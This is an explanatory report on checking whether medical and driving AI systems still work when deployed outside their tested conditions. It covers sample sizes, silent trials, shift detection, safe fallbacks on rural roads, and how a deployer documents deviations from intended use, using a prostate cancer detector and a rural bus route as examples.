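The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent, so ten slides from one patient don't count as ten cancers. The diagnoses must also be correct, future cancers must resemble these, and the hospital must have chosen the number of cases in advance instead of stopping when the results looked good. The 95% sensitivity figure applies to the whole mix of cancers and may not hold for each type. If six of the 59 were lobular carcinomas, finding all six would only support a sensitivity above about 61% for that type.

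A deployer needs to count false alarms separately. If the detector leaves 270 of 300 benign biopsies unflagged, its specificity is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

### Counting rural miles

A vehicle operator can't assemble a set of crashes in the same way, so it has to count miles. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). To exclude a rate above one per million miles with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough crash-free miles to bring this probability down to 5% at that rate:

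m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 million miles

All 3 million must be rural miles. If 2% of a fleet's driving is rural, the fleet has to drive 150 million miles in total. Ten vehicles each driving 50,000 rural miles a year would need six years. A single crash would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million rural miles.

The weakest assumption is that the rate stays constant. The developer would probably update the software many times in six years, and the older miles count only if the updates didn't make rural driving more dangerous. The test conditions must also resemble those of the planned service, since 3 million miles on dry asphalt are little evidence about gravel or snow. If a safety driver is on board, the operator has to judge which takeovers prevented a crash. Simulations and test tracks can reveal faults much sooner, but they can't establish the crash rate on real roads.

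### Running the model silently

A silent trial, also called shadow mode, shows how a model will work with a hospital's live systems, which stored cases don't show. The model processes new cases as they arrive, but staff don't see the output, so it doesn't affect care. As *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out, these cases reflect the real mix of patients, equipment and working routines.

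The trial can measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking for missing data, delays and patients the model doesn't support. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* adds the expected number of alerts, because staff can respond to only a limited number.

At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers silently ran a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the trial covered 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. The team stored each prediction on admission and later compared it with the actual stay.

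A cancer detector is harder to check, because a cancer that the pathologist missed may go unnoticed. Suppose 100 biopsies contain cancer and pathologists find it in 95. The detector flags 90 of those 95 and one of the other five. Its sensitivity is 94.7% when measured against the pathologists' diagnoses, but its true sensitivity is 91%. The hospital can reduce this error by having a second pathologist review every slide the detector flagged and a random sample of the slides that neither the detector nor the first pathologist flagged.

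Hospitals have little agreed guidance on how to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) notes that silent trials have received less attention than model development or formal clinical evaluation. The team found that researchers varied greatly in how they ran the trials and what they measured, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A claim that a model "passed a silent trial" therefore means little without the number of cases, the measures used and the pass mark.

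### Releasing in stages

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the model. Pathologists might ignore a detector with too many false alarms, or read unflagged slides less carefully. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that frequent agreement between staff and a model may reflect either sensible reliance or overreliance. It recommends comparing outcomes with and without the model, ideally with random assignment.

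The hospital could first give the detector's results to a few pathologists after they have recorded their own diagnoses. If the detector finds additional cancers without too many false alarms, more pathologists could start using it. Letting it decide which slides to read first, or which need less attention, would be riskier and would come later. A rural vehicle service could begin on one paved route in dry daylight with a safety driver, then add night, rain and gravel one at a time so that the cause of any new problem is easier to find.

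Each stage needs a stopping rule set in advance. For instance, the hospital might pause if the detector's sensitivity falls below an agreed limit. The hospital also needs a way to return to its old routine the same day.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a British hospital trust used results from the silent stage to choose the system's settings and prepare a formal safety case before letting the system influence care in the live stage.

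### How hospitals monitor AI in practice

A model that fitted at release may stop fitting when the hospital replaces a scanner or the developer updates the software. Few hospitals seem to check for this systematically. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten weren't monitoring AI, mainly because many of their projects were still at an early stage of validation.

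The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, and much of the experience with it came from testing before deployment. One American radiologist used language-processing software to extract diagnoses from the reports. This allows many more cases to be checked, but the software can misread ambiguous reports. Some departments let radiologists flag AI errors with a button or a form. One interviewee objected that people tend to click when the AI is wrong and not when it is right, so the clicks can't be used to calculate an error rate.

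The radiologists complained most often about a lack of time and money. One had done the work unpaid, and another said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring. Several wanted to check high-risk tools, such as stroke software, much more often than less urgent ones, and to test again after any change of hardware or software. Chow and colleagues also cite a joint statement by several radiology societies that recommends re-evaluating each model at least once a year.

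The sample is small, and Chow and colleagues chose people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments may do less. Practice may also have improved since 2024. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, still found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use.

### Watching the share of flagged cases

A short-staffed hospital can monitor the share of slides that the detector flags, the simplest measure that doesn't require waiting for diagnoses. In the earlier worked example with 5% cancer, the detector normally flags 11% of slides. With 1,000 slides a week, chance alone would rarely move that share outside 8% to 14%, three standard errors either way. The scanner that raises every score increases the share to 34%, and the one that lowers every score reduces it to 4%, so either change would trigger an alarm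 within a week.

A deployer can't tell from the alarm alone why the share changed. A new screening programme could also change it by sending the laboratory more patients without cancer. The share could even stay at 11% if the detector missed more cancers but produced equally many additional false positives.

### Detecting a shift in the inputs

More elaborate methods compare the images or the numerical features that a network extracts from them. A two-sample test estimates how likely a difference as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. *Complexity of Resting Cortical Activity Predicts Neurophysiological Responses to Theta-Burst Stimulation* applied it to each input at the 5% significance level to investigate why its brain-stimulation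 model had failed on new data. A hospital that tests 100 features at this level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed, so it needs a stricter level for each feature.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a function k that measures how similar two images are:

MMD² = average k(source, source) + average k(target, target) − 2 × average k(source, target)

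One approach is to compare how similar images are across the source and target sets with how similar they are within each set. If the two sets have the same distribution, the difference is close to zero. Another approach is to train a classifier to tell source images from target images. If it does better than guessing on images it wasn't trained on, the sets differ. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested three deep-learning shift detectors in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They were concerned about cases such as a product that is developed on varied images but used mainly in hospitals with lower-quality images.

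*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, explains why a positive test is hard to interpret. The features can move in a direction that has no effect on the output of the model's final layer, so its answers stay the same. But the model's outputs may also stay nearly stable under a change that later causes errors in one group of patients.

### Predicting the loss from distance

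Measuring how much the new images differ from the training images might be more informative than testing whether they differ at all. One such measure, transport distance, is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Ahmed, Lu and Kalpathy-Cramer tested this measure on 108,230 mammograms from four types of scanner in *Distance Metrics Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance of AI Oncology Models for Clinical Deployment* (2025). They trained models on one scanner type at a time and measured their performance on the others. Performance fell as distance increased, with an average correlation of −0.977.

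That relation is very strong, but the study had only four types of scanner, so each correlation apparently rests on a handful of points. In addition, the models rated breast density rather than looking for cancer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest plotting distance against performance on well-understood data and using the plot to predict performance at a new site. This could work for another mammography scanner, but a plot made from scanners used on prostate slides would be a poor guide to breast slides, which might lie well beyond its range and differ in other ways.

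### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is its confidence. Several methods use confidence to estimate accuracy on unlabelled cases. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in the source setting, and its average confidence is 90% there and 84% in the target setting.

- Average confidence takes the target figure directly, so the estimate is 84%.
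- Difference of confidences adds the change in confidence to the source accuracy, so the estimate is 80% − 6% = 74%.
- Thresholded confidence first finds the level that 80% of source cases exceed, to match the source accuracy. If 71% of target cases exceed it, the estimate is 71%.

Lu and colleagues compared these methods in 2022 with their own, which uses conformal prediction. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers for each case instead of one. Their method averages the model's scores within each set, then averages over all the cases. (They print the second formula above with the absolute size of the change, which could never predict a loss, but their results fit the version given here.)

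The table compares the methods' errors with those from the much simpler estimate that accuracy stays the same. The errors for that estimate are calculated from rounded accuracies. The mammography models rated breast density, and the tissue models were used to detect tumour in Camelyon17.

| Change of setting | True accuracy | Error if we assume no change | Error of the methods | Error after temperature scaling |
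|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mammography scanner 1 → 2 | 70% → 58% | 12 points | 21–34 | 5–13 |
| Mammography scanner 1 → 3 | 70% → 68% | 2 points | 17–29 | 2–7 |
| Mammography scanner 1 → 4 | 70% → 51% | 19 points | 24–37 | 4–20 |
| Mammograms from an outside institution | 67% → 52% | 15 points | 21–39 | 8–17 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 99% → 85% | 14 points | 9–21 | 4–8 |

In all four mammography tests, assuming no loss of performance would have been more accurate than using any of the estimation methods without temperature scaling. Their estimates were generally too high because the models assigned high confidence to wrong predictions. Temperature scaling reduces this overconfidence by dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Scaling improved the estimates a great deal, but the best method varied between changes of setting, and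 a hospital without labels wouldn't know which to trust. Commercial products also rarely give customers the raw outputs needed for scaling.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each case is and rejects cases whose scores exceed a cutoff. The score may be based on how low the model's confidence is or, as in the mammogram filter described earlier, on how far the case is from stored training examples.

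When unfamiliar slides are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 slides are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones. It flags 18 unfamiliar slides and 49 ordinary ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false. The model may still diagnose an unfamiliar slide correctly.

A deployer needs new labels to detect a pure concept shift, such as a new definition of "positive". None of these label-free methods can detect it, because the images, the features and the model's confidence all stay the same.

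### Uncertainty in driving models

A self-driving car has to recognise unfamiliar conditions while driving. One way to do this is to train several models on the same task and measure how much they disagree. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner built on this principle. Each model rates how likely a human expert would be to choose each possible path, and the planner prefers the path whose lowest rating is highest.

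Their example has three models and three paths:

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Model C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowest rating | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In this example, model A alone would choose path 1 and model B alone would choose path 2, and both paths end in a crash. The planner chooses path 3, which every model rates at 0.3 or higher.

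The team trained planners in one simulated town and tested them on types of road that the town didn't have. The table shows the share of trips completed without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier planner with a single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several models, average rating | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Several models, worst rating | 87% | 88% | 42% |

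The improvement is substantial, but a car that fails on more than half of its trips through roundabouts isn't safe to use. Filos and colleagues also recorded the models' disagreement four seconds before crashes and found that it was a useful warning, unlike the earlier planner's own probability. At 80 km/h, a car covers 89 metres in four seconds, which is enough distance to stop on dry asphalt.

When disagreement between the models exceeds a limit, the car can hand control to a driver or switch to a safer policy. In a further version, the planner learned from what the expert did next. Its success rate rose with each demonstration, but it could also forget what it had learned before. A more basic weakness is that all the models learn from the same data, so if that data contains no fords, they might all agree on driving into deep water.

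### Checking the ODD while driving

A runtime check of the operational design domain (ODD) compares current conditions with those the developer designed the system for, whether or not the model seems uncertain. A car can look up the road type and speed limit on a map, and use its sensors to estimate rain, light, visibility and grip. If a condition is outside the permitted range, or the car can't measure it, the car should hand over control or begin a fallback.

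*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a general design of this kind, with a model of normal operation, a threshold and an alert. The paper mentions self-driving cars, but its experiment tested the detection of unannounced meals in data from five people with automated insulin pumps, so it provides no evidence about roads.

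The check can fail if its measurements are wrong. Rural maps may be out of date, and fog can block the view of the camera that is supposed to detect it, as in the crashes that led to the Tesla investigation. A second type of sensor, or a weather service, would help. The car also has to check the road ahead so that the driver has time to take over. If a driver needs ten seconds, a car travelling at 80 km/h must start the handover at least 222 metres before the asphalt ends.

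### A safe fallback on a rural road

If nobody takes over, the car has to reach a state with as little risk as possible. On a city street this may mean pulling over to the kerb, but a narrow rural road may have no shoulder, and stopping in the lane can be dangerous.

Suppose the car stops just beyond a bend, where a following driver can see it from 60 metres away. That driver is travelling at 80 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². They need about 75 metres to stop, so they would hit the car at about 47 km/h. The impact would be faster on gravel.

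A better fallback is often to slow down, switch on the hazard lights and continue to the next lay-by, field entrance or straight section. The car can do this only if enough of its sensors and software still work, so a backup system should be able to follow the road at low speed. The operator can prepare by mapping safe stopping places and avoiding stretches of road that have none. It should also check mobile coverage, since a stranded car without a signal can't call for remote help. If the brakes or steering are failing, an immediate stop may still be the least bad choice.

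### Per-patient similarity checks or mandatory local tests?

Local tests require labelled cases and staff time, and small hospitals have less of both. Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute, a US health-policy think tank, proposed an alternative in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (May 2026). In his method, which he calls Digital Similarity Analysis, software would compare each patient's image with the images the developer used to train and test the device.

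The software would compare the patient's image with the developer's training and test images, which would stay private. It would combine four measures: the image's similarity to the training set as a whole, the share of training images that closely resemble it, its similarity to the test set as a whole, and its similarity to the closest test image. Similarity to the test images would count for more, because the developer has checked the device's answers on those. If the image were an outlier, the physician could choose not to use the device, seek further confirmation, or use the result with less confidence.

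The proposed check could catch gaps that a demographic summary would miss, because a training set can include enough patients of a given age or ethnicity and still contain no image like this patient's. It would also pick up differences caused by scanners or technicians. Its other advantages are that it would be voluntary and, Coleman expects, cheap, because many hospitals could share the software.

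Nobody has tested this method. Coleman acknowledges that researchers would have to find the thresholds by experiment, and that an outlier flag does not predict an error. The comparison would use general visual features rather than the device's own, so it could classify an image as ordinary even if the image contained something the device handles badly. It could also miss a change in how common cancer is, because every image might still look familiar. Setting the thresholds would require labelled cases from many hospitals, so the method wouldn't remove the need for local data.

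Coleman objects to the alternatives mainly because of their cost. He expects third-party certification to require expensive data and experts, which could widen the gap between rich hospitals and rural ones. Certification for the whole market also describes a device at one moment, and it may not fit a particular hospital, which is a reason to test locally with the hospital's own scanner and patients. Coleman notes that if certification used each health system's own data, individual systems would pay less but the total cost would rise.

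Hospitals may skip local testing unless it is mandatory. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project behind that paper, told the eye-care magazine mivision that she would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI. A mandate would prevent a hospital from relying entirely on a developer's results from elsewhere. But until there is an agreed way to run these trials, a hospital could comply by running one too small to reveal problems.

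A small hospital that sees 20 breast cancers a year would need about three years to collect 59, by which time the developer may have replaced the software. Chow and colleagues report a suggestion that regional imaging networks pool expertise and build shared sets of diagnosed cases. Ten hospitals of that size could together collect 59 cancers in under four months.

Pooled results apply to each hospital only if its equipment and patients are similar to the others', so each would still need a small check of its own. Finding all 20 of a year's cancers would support only the claim that sensitivity is above 86%, but missing five would be a clear reason to stop. A rule that required the pooled test and this local check would be much easier for a rural hospital to meet than one that required a full validation at every site. A similarity check could be added once someone has shown that its warnings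 predict errors.

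## How should a deployer document assumptions and deviations from intended use?

Before first using a system, a deployer should record how its own conditions differ from those the developer tested, why it wants to go ahead anyway, and what result would make it stop. The developer can't supply most of this, because only the hospital knows how its laboratory stains breast biopsies and only the vehicle operator knows which of its roads are gravel. Existing laws and standards cover parts of such a record, but none of those described below combines them in one form.

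### What the developer supplies and what the deployer adds

A model card is a short summary of a model's intended use, test results and known limitations. A medical device also comes with instructions for use, and a driving system with a description of its operational design domain (ODD). Developers write these documents for all their customers, so the documents can't describe any one hospital or road network.

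The stated use can vary between countries. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA approved Paige's prostate detector only for checking a diagnosis the pathologist has already made. Its British and European approvals also let pathologists consult it during their first reading. The British and European version has a map of suspicious tissue that the American one lacks. A hospital therefore needs to record the product's name, the software version and the intended-use statement that applies in its country.

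| Subject | What the developer supplies | What only the deployer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use or ODD | What staff will do with the output, and why that differs |
| Patients or roads | Where and on whom it tested the system | Local mix of diseases, or the surface, markings and speed limit of each route |
| Equipment | Supported scanners or sensors | Installed equipment, and how staff prepare slides or maintain vehicles |
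| Workflow | Recommended way of working | Who sees the output and when, and what other software it passes through |
| Performance | Its own test results | Results on local cases or roads |
| Changes | Notes on each new version | When it installed the version, and whether it repeated the local test |

Deployers can easily overlook the workflow when they document their assumptions. Three NHS trusts in England used the same Paige software but connected it in different ways. One linked it to the laboratory's information system, another linked it to its specimen-tracking system, and the third exported images to the cloud every day. Jia and colleagues warn that a pathologist who must switch between separate screens may match a result to the wrong patient. That risk depends on the hospital's setup, so testing the detector alone would not measure it.

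### What laws, standards and guidance require

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between developer and deployer. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply instructions that state its intended purpose, its accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital that changed the stain it uses on tissue slides would have to consider whether the new slides still met that requirement.

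Neither article requires the deployer to record its reasons for departing from the instructions, because under Article 26 the deployer is supposed to follow them. A hospital thinking of departing from them would also need to check whether doing so would make it take on the developer's legal duties.

According to Jia and colleagues, the clinical safety standard DCB0160 already requires NHS hospitals in England to have a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case covers one deployment, so it's a natural place to explain a deviation from the intended use.

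For vehicles, the international standard ISO 34503 provides a common way to describe an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). An operator can describe its own routes under the same headings and compare them with the developer's ODD. The comparison shows which conditions on those routes fall outside the ODD, but not how well the vehicle drives in the conditions the ODD covers.

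In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the results an organisation should aim for, and three of them bear directly on a change of setting:

- MAP 1.1 covers documenting the intended purposes, the settings in which people will use the system, and assumptions about its purposes, uses and risks.
- MEASURE 2.3 covers demonstrating performance in conditions similar to the deployment setting.
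- MEASURE 2.5 covers demonstrating that the system is valid and reliable, and documenting how far its results apply beyond the conditions in which the developer built it.

Under MAP 1.1, the hospital might write that it assumes malignant glands look similar enough in the breast and the prostate for the model to work on both. Under MEASURE 2.5, it would note that the developer's evidence covers only prostate biopsies. MEASURE 2.3 would then require a test on breast biopsies.

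NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a July 2025 White House plan told the institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The three provisions don't mention those subjects, but their wording or numbering could still change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* also announces an April 2026 concept note for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, which may become relevant to transport operators.

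The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) advises clinicians to confirm that the developer trained and tested an imaging tool on data that match their patients, the body part, the equipment and the required image quality. It also tells them always to use the tool as intended, which would rule out using the prostate detector on breast biopsies.

Guidance for pathologists is less settled. Jia and colleagues report that the College of American Pathologists has provisional guidelines on evaluating and deploying AI, and that Britain's Royal College of Pathologists intends to write detailed ones.

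| Instrument | Status | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Law; applies to AI in medical devices from August 2028 | Developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Law; same date | Deployer |
| DCB0160 | Required standard for the NHS in England | Deployer |
| ISO 34503 | Standard; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Whoever describes the ODD, usually the developer |
| AI RMF, from NIST | Voluntary framework, under revision | Developer or deployer |
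| Scenario from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | Advice | Clinicians |

### The hazard analysis for Paige Prostate

Jia and colleagues show in detail how a deployer can look for risks that the developer may not have foreseen. Their team of safety engineers, AI specialists and clinicians based the analysis on one of the three NHS trusts.

They began by mapping the path of a biopsy from the clinic to the final report. The laboratory scans each slide, and its information system uses specimen and stain codes to select the prostate slides for Paige. If Paige's detector flags a slide, a second Paige program gives it a Gleason grade and measures the tumour. The pathologist sees these results only after clicking a button, which is meant to encourage an independent first look.

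The team then searched for hazards with a method called SHARD. For each flow of information, they considered what could happen if it were missing, unintended, early, late or incorrect. An early result made no practical sense here, but the team identified eight hazards from the other four possibilities. They rated how likely the software was to make each error and how much harm the error could do.

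| Type of failure | Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Software doesn't flag a slide with cancer | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Unintended | Software flags a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Incorrect | On a cancer slide, the marker points to benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Incorrect | Map leaves out part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
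| Incorrect | Map includes benign tissue as well as the tumour | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Incorrect | Map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Late | Result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

"Significant" severity means death or permanent harm, but the combined ratings don't show this. A missed cancer and an overly large map are both rated "moderate", which the team's scale describes as a risk where non-serious injury is possible. A hospital that copies the method should therefore keep the severity next to the overall rating, so that an approver sees both.

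Severity also depends on how the hospital uses the software. A late result is negligible here because pathologists can report without the software. A hospital that relied on it to get through the daily workload would have to rate the same delay as more severe.

Next, the team looked for the causes of each hazard and the controls that limit it. The hospital didn't want Paige to receive patients' identities, so its systems removed them before sending the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards. One possible cause was an error in this matching, which could put a result in the wrong patient's record.

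The hospital's IT staff reduced this risk by creating a unique link for each patient's results. The team judged that this control roughly offset the new risk. A developer could foresee that results might reach the wrong record but could hardly describe the extra steps each customer would add.

The team drew a bow-tie diagram for one hazard involving the marker that shows the most suspicious spot on a slide. In an earlier study, before the software had a tissue map, a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the marker pointed to benign tissue. The diagram shows the hazard's causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the controls between them. If all the controls are on the right, the hospital can limit the damage but can't prevent the hazard from occurring.

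The same error occurred during the NHS deployment. The marker pointed to benign tissue on a slide where the cancer measured only 0.6 mm, but the map highlighted the cancer, along with some benign areas. The team rated the hazard's severity as negligible because pathologists rarely rely on the marker alone. They accept that this rating would have to change if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the slide. That could easily happen unnoticed, so a hospital should check for it.

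The last step was the safety case, which starts from the claim that the hospital has sufficient controls in place and divides it into narrower claims about each hazard and its causes. Evidence should support the narrowest claims, but the published version marks all of them as still to be developed, with the evidence to come from the local safety team and the wider evaluation.

The team also lacked the operational data to calculate how often the errors occur, so the probabilities are expert judgements. Two of the seven authors had worked for Paige. The paper is therefore a good guide to finding hazards, but it doesn't establish that the deployment was safe.

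The method works just as well for a planned deviation. On breast biopsies, a missing result could be an unflagged lobular carcinoma, and an unintended one could be a false alarm on sclerosing adenosis. An incorrect result would be almost certain in the NHS workflow, because any flagged slide goes on to the grading program, which could give a breast tumour a meaningless Gleason score. The workflow map also shows that the deployer can stop this at the specimen codes, because breast slides can't reach the software unless someone changes the rule on those codes or enters the wrong one.

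For a car on a rural road, a missing result could be a failure to detect a deer, and an unintended one could be hard braking for a harmless shadow. The car might also misjudge where the road's edge is, ask the driver to take over too late, or start a turn too early, before it reaches the junction.

### Checking assumptions by machine

A hazard analysis takes a lot of experts' time, and few hospitals could repeat it for every software update. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) proposes using software to check some of the assumptions.

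The researchers first interviewed 20 people who had developed or deployed machine-learning systems. They counted a problem as a mismatch if someone had made a wrong assumption and sharing information would have prevented the problem. They found 140 mismatches in the interviews and traced them to 232 missing pieces of information.

The trained model accounted for 36% of the missing information, most often because its developers hadn't passed on test cases or specifications. Another 16% concerned the computing environment where the model ran, and 15% concerned the task and its purpose. More than half of the gaps about the environment were missing logs, performance measures or user feedback. One data scientist explained that the team couldn't investigate a bad prediction without the input that had caused it. A deployer therefore needs to send information to the developer as well as receive it.

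The study can't show what share of all failures better documentation would prevent, because Lewis and colleagues deliberately left out problems that information couldn't have solved. They also interviewed their existing contacts, most of whom were data scientists.

Their proposal is to store each fact about the model, the data and the environment as a named attribute in a file with a fixed format. A mismatch then becomes a condition that software can test. The paper's abstract examples check whether two attributes are equal, whether a sum exceeds a limit, and whether two distributions differ. For the two cases here, such conditions could include:

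- the specimen's organ is not among the organs in the stated use;
- the installed software version is not the version the hospital tested;
- the distance travelled before braking plus the braking distance exceeds the distance at which the car reliably detects obstacles.

The last condition depends on the road surface. In the earlier example at 80 km/h, the sum was 52 metres on asphalt and 73 metres on gravel. A car that reliably detects obstacles at 60 metres meets the condition on asphalt but not on gravel.

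To compare distributions, Lewis and colleagues suggest a chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts are from the expected ones:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose 90% of a driving model's training images show roads with painted lines, 8% unmarked asphalt and 2% gravel. The operator photographs 500 randomly chosen points on its own roads and finds 400 with painted lines, 60 with unmarked asphalt and 40 with gravel. If its roads matched the training data, it would expect 450, 40 and 10:

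χ² = 50²/450 + 20²/40 + 30²/10 ≈ 5.6 + 10 + 90 = 105.6

With three categories, any value above about 6 is significant at the 5% level. Gravel contributes 90 of the 105.6, so the operator can also see which difference is largest. But if the training data contained no gravel, the expected count would be zero and the formula would fail. A separate condition therefore has to flag any local category missing from the training data, which is often the most serious gap.

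In 2021, the file formats and checking tools were still plans, and Lewis and colleagues had yet to test them in industry. They also pointed out that existing documents, such as model cards, weren't machine-readable and mainly helped people choose or evaluate a model. Even a good tool could only compare what people had entered. It could confirm that the hospital had recorded a local test with 59 cancers, but not that the cases were consecutive or the diagnoses correct.

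### A deviation record for both cases

The record below combines the hazard analysis with conditions that people or software can check. It is a worked example, not an official form. The hospital, the vehicle operator and all their figures are invented.

| Field | Prostate detector on breast biopsies | City driving model on a rural bus route |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Flagging prostate needle biopsies for a second look | Paved roads with painted lines, up to 60 km/h, in dry daylight |
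| Conditions covered by evidence | Prostate biopsies from one model of scanner | Streets in two cities |
| Local conditions | Breast needle biopsies; same stain and scanner; 5% contain cancer | 11 km paved with painted lines, 3 km gravel; speed limits of 60 and 80 km/h; tractors and deer |
| Gaps | Different organ; unfamiliar benign lesions and types of cancer | Gravel; higher speeds; farm vehicles and animals; few safe stopping places |
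| Reason for deviation | Shorter reading times | No other bus to the nearest clinic |
| Local test result | Found 51 of 59 cancers, including 2 of 6 lobular carcinomas; flagged 84 of 300 benign biopsies. Required result: all 59 cancers | 4,000 km on the paved section with a safety driver; no crashes; 6 takeovers, 5 at the same bend |
| Limits on use | No use in patient care; research on stored slides only | Paved section only; dry daylight; 60 km/h; safety driver on board, who steers through the bend; mapped stopping places |
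| Approver | Head of pathology: **refused** | Head of operations: **approved with limits**, after the developer confirmed in writing that the paved section is within the ODD |
| Monitoring trigger | Any breast slide reaches the detector | Any takeover, software update, or change to the road surface or markings |
| Stopping rule | Withdraw the result and fix the specimen-code rule the same day | Suspend the service after any collision, or two takeovers at one place in a week |
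| Review date | In 12 months, or when the developer adds breast biopsies to the stated use | In 3 months, and before winter |

The hospital could have refused after filling in the first four fields, because the use is outside the developer's statement of intended use and no evidence covers breast biopsies. The local test makes the decision easy, because the system found only 51 of 59 cancers. That is a sensitivity of 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 94%, and even the top of that range is below the 95% the hospital wanted to establish.

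Half of the eight missed cancers were lobular carcinomas, although these made up only a tenth of the cancers in the test. The detector also flagged 28% of the benign biopsies, which would add work.

The reason for the deviation is also weak, because pathologists would save time mainly on the unflagged slides, where the missed cancers would be.

Even if the detector had found all 59 cancers, the hospital shouldn't have approved it for routine use immediately, because the test included too few lobular carcinomas and the legal questions would have remained. In that case, a small trial with a few pathologists might have been reasonable.

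The vehicle operator can approve a limited service because it has addressed each gap. It has excluded gravel roads, capped the speed and mapped places to stop. The safety driver has to stay because farm vehicles and animals may still be on the route. Driving 4,000 km without a crash rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one crash per 1,300 km, which is far too little evidence to justify removing the driver. The takeovers are more informative because five of the six happened at one bend, where the operator can act immediately.

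Limits on use can create new problems, as the NHS hospital's privacy rule did. Where the speed limit is 80 km/h, a bus that keeps to 60 km/h may tempt other drivers to overtake dangerously. The operator should add this to the list of gaps and perhaps have the bus pull over regularly to let traffic pass. Ending the route where the asphalt stops also leaves people along the gravel road without a service, which is a reason to collect evidence on how the bus drives on gravel before running it there.

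The approver needs the authority to stop the system as well as to start it. NIST's *Manage*, part of the advice that accompanies the AI RMF, recommends deciding who is responsible for deactivating a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. It also recommends setting thresholds for deactivation, preparing a backup, and deciding what the system must achieve before it returns to use. In the bus example, the backup could be an ordinary bus with a driver, and the operator should know in advance who will send it.

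The same advice covers recording the risks that remain after the deployer has applied its controls (residual risks) and telling the system's users about them. For instance, the safety driver on the rural bus should know that nobody has tested how well the bus detects deer.

Some deviations happen by accident, for example when a technician enters the wrong specimen code and a breast slide goes to the prostate detector. The deployer should record these separately, with the date, the software version, the output, whether anyone acted on it, and what the deployer changed afterwards. A single case may be a mistake, but several in a month suggest that staff are using the software for an unapproved purpose. The deployer should also report such cases to the developer, which might otherwise never learn about them.

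### Do people complete, read and act on these documents?

The available evidence is limited and mostly discouraging. A deployer may struggle to fill in even the first field, because nearly all the European radiology statements described earlier were incomplete. The FDA's warning about stroke software suggests that people may not read even clear documents. Most of the radiologists in the interview study weren't monitoring their AI systems, so a monitoring trigger in a record could go unnoticed.

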